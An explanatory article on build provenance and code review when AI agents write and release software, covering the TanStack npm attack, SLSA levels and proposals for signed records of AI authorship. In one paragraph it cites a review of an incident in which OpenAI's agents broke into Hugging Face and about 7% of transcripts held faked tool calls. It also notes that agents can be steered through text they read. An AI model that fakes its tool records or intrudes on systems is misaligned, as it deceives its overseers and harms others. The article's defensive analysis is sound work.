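The packages had valid signatures, but according to SLSA's analysis, npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. Several reports had wrongly described the attestations as Level 3. The build platform lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires, which stops one build from planting files in another build's cache or reaching the platform's signing secrets. SLSA concludes that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack.

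SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but its published requirements support the correction. In its analysis, SLSA also acknowledges that the unsafe workflow setting that let the attackers in was outside the framework's scope. A GitHub project currently reaches Level 3 by using a shared workflow, which moves some of its users' trust to whoever controls that workflow.

The packages came from the expected repository and workflow, so checking for that would not have helped. But both automated runs that published them ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that a simpler check, an alert for packages published by failed runs, would have detected the attack within minutes. Companies that got their packages from an independent rebuilder would also have avoided the hostile code in TanStack's build system.

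The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other companies. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and that nobody gained unauthorized access to customers' production systems.

Attacks through a project's own release process are still a small part of the problem. Santos-Grueiro counted 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages, of which 119 (2.8%) came through the project's trusted publisher. But a valid attestation is most misleading in these cases. In June 2026, an attacker who had taken over a GitHub account used Red Hat's existing build process to republish 32 packages with malware, according to *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat*, a blog post by the vendor getcommit.dev.

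### Who approved the source code?

Build provenance begins with a commit. SLSA defines source code as something that people directly wrote or reviewed, and adds that "we do not trace the provenance back any further." Code that an agent wrote and nobody read doesn't fit this definition, but a build service processes it like any other code.

Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track, which covers how a change gets into a project and has four levels. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 requires a permanent history and a tamper-resistant record of who made each change, when, and under which rules. Level 3 requires the project to enforce its chosen rules continuously, and Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

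A trusted person has to be a human, so an agent can't count as one of the two. Two people have to review code that an agent submits from its own account, but only one colleague has to approve the same code if a developer submits it under their own account. Level 4 therefore gives developers a reason to submit an agent's work as their own.

Even a completely accurate record of which account made each commit can be a poor guide to who or what wrote the code. Models generated all the code for the mathematics project in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), but 83.3% of its commits were under human accounts.

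SLSA also lets a project exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, from two-person review, provided that no one person can change the robot's identity or code alone. A coding agent seems a poor fit for this exemption because its behavior also depends on the text it reads. A stranger may be able to influence the agent through a bug report or a web page, even if nobody can alter its program.

A project could add its own label for AI-assisted changes to a Source Track summary, which can include properties the project defines. But each project would decide what its label means, so customers couldn't easily compare labels from different suppliers.

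### Signed statements of AI authorship

Some developers have proposed recording the model's role directly with in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software. An in-toto statement identifies a subject, such as a commit, and contains claims about it in a format called a predicate.

*Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft from May, proposes a predicate for AI authorship. The predicate classifies a commit as human, AI-assisted or fully AI-written, and has fields for the model, the person who approved the result and a hash of the prompt. Someone who has the prompt can check that it matches the recorded hash, without making the prompt public.

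For AI-assisted commits, the draft also requires the human share of the work as a number from 0 to 1. If a developer rewrote one of the six lines in `read_rate`, the share by line count would be 0.17, even though that line fixed the flaw. The draft requires a signature but does not specify who should sign or how to measure the share. The signature could show who entered 0.17, but it could not show whether the number is right.

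*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), from the software company JFrog, proposes a more detailed record. Software separate from the agent records the agent's prompts, replies and tool use in logs. When the developer commits the code, that software signs a statement linking the commit to hashes of the logs and naming the person accountable for the work. A later check can block the release if the statement is missing or a log has changed. If a model or tool is found to be compromised, the developer's company can search the logs for the affected commits.

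Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that a statement is true or complete, and that the record omits any session the software did not capture. They recommend keeping the logs and the signing key out of the agent's reach. They cite an outside review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The review found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, which supports their recommendation. Their paper describes a design and reports no results from using it.

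On June 30, 2026, the TODO Group, a network for companies' open source offices, saw a demonstration of another approach, an experimental project called OpenFab. OpenFab turns a written request into a specification with automatic tests, has a model write or change the code, and signs a record of the process if the tests pass. A project can require approval from a set number of people, and OpenFab prevents contributors from merging their own changes. The record stays with the code, so people can check it offline or after the project moves to another hosting service. The same prompt may produce different code each time, so nobody can verify the record by rerunning the prompt.

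| Proposal | Who makes the claim? | Who can check it? | What happens to code pasted from a chat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft authorship predicate | Whoever signs the statement | Anyone with the signer's details can check the signature, but not the human share | It appears as human unless the developer discloses it |
| JFrog's process evidence | The company's logging software | People with access to the logs | The logs omit the chat |
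| OpenFab | OpenFab and the people who approve the change | Anyone with the code and its record | The record covers only work done through OpenFab |

All three can miss pasted code, as unsigned edit logs can. Signing would not have fixed the false Copilot credits in VS Code either, because the editor would have signed them too.

Signed records are more promising inside a company that requires its developers to use managed agents. The company can compare the logs with the commits and investigate gaps. A customer still has to trust that the company captured every session, and will rarely be able to read logs that contain private code and prompts.

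### Agents that can release software

A project that uses Sigstore has no permanent signing key for an agent to steal, but an agent that can start the release workflow doesn't need one. Suppose the shop's agent can merge its own changes and publish a new version. If it adds a squatted package by mistake, the build service will still sign the release, and the attestation will correctly name the shop's repository and workflow. The signature would show that the agent used the approved process, even though no person had approved the release.

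A safer arrangement lets the agent prepare a release but not publish it. npm supports staged publishing, in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. Since September 2026, maintainers have been able to approve a staged version only after npm scans it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). The same update lets a package use separate publishing workflows for staged and stable versions, so a project could give its agent access only to the staging workflow.

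This works only if the agent can't change the rules or approve its own release. For instance, the person's second login factor must not be available on the computer where the agent runs. Other ways to publish must also be closed. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned that users could still publish some packages with ordinary tokens, and that an attacker who took over an account could turn trusted publishing off.

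### Is human approval good evidence?

A signed approval shows that a particular account accepted a particular version of the code. SLSA Level 4 requires reviewers to see the changes clearly and approve the final version. It doesn't limit the size of a change or require proof that anyone read it, so two people can approve 5,000 generated lines in a minute and produce a valid record.

Some evidence suggests that heavy AI use makes code review less thorough. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated reviews came to cover more pull requests than human reviews did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without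 comment.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and so did the number of fixes after merging. Reviewers may therefore have been skipping comments that weren't needed. But some security flaws go unnoticed for years, so these measures can't rule out a loss of security. The study covers one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

A lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code. In a survey of 239 reviewers, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that writing feedback ranked lower among the uses of their time for AI-written pull requests than for human ones, while working through complicated logic ranked about the same. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without an explanation, even when the tests passed, for all eight kinds of change covered. But these reviewers were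 reporting their own habits and attitudes, and people with twice as many pull requests to review may not review them as carefully as they intend to.

Approval is more convincing when the change is small. *Pomona* (2026) describes a system at Bloomberg that proposes small improvements to existing code. The team accepted 32 of its 39 pull requests, 25 of them with no comments or other interaction beyond the required human review. The lack of comments is less worrying there, because a reviewer can reasonably read a small change in full and find nothing to add.

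A project could split a large generated change into parts that a person can review and record what the reviewer checked in each. SLSA allows projects to attach signed test results, as well as approvals, to a source record. A signed test result showing that `read_rate` rejects `nan` would be better evidence that the flaw is gone than another approval from someone who may not have thought to try that input.
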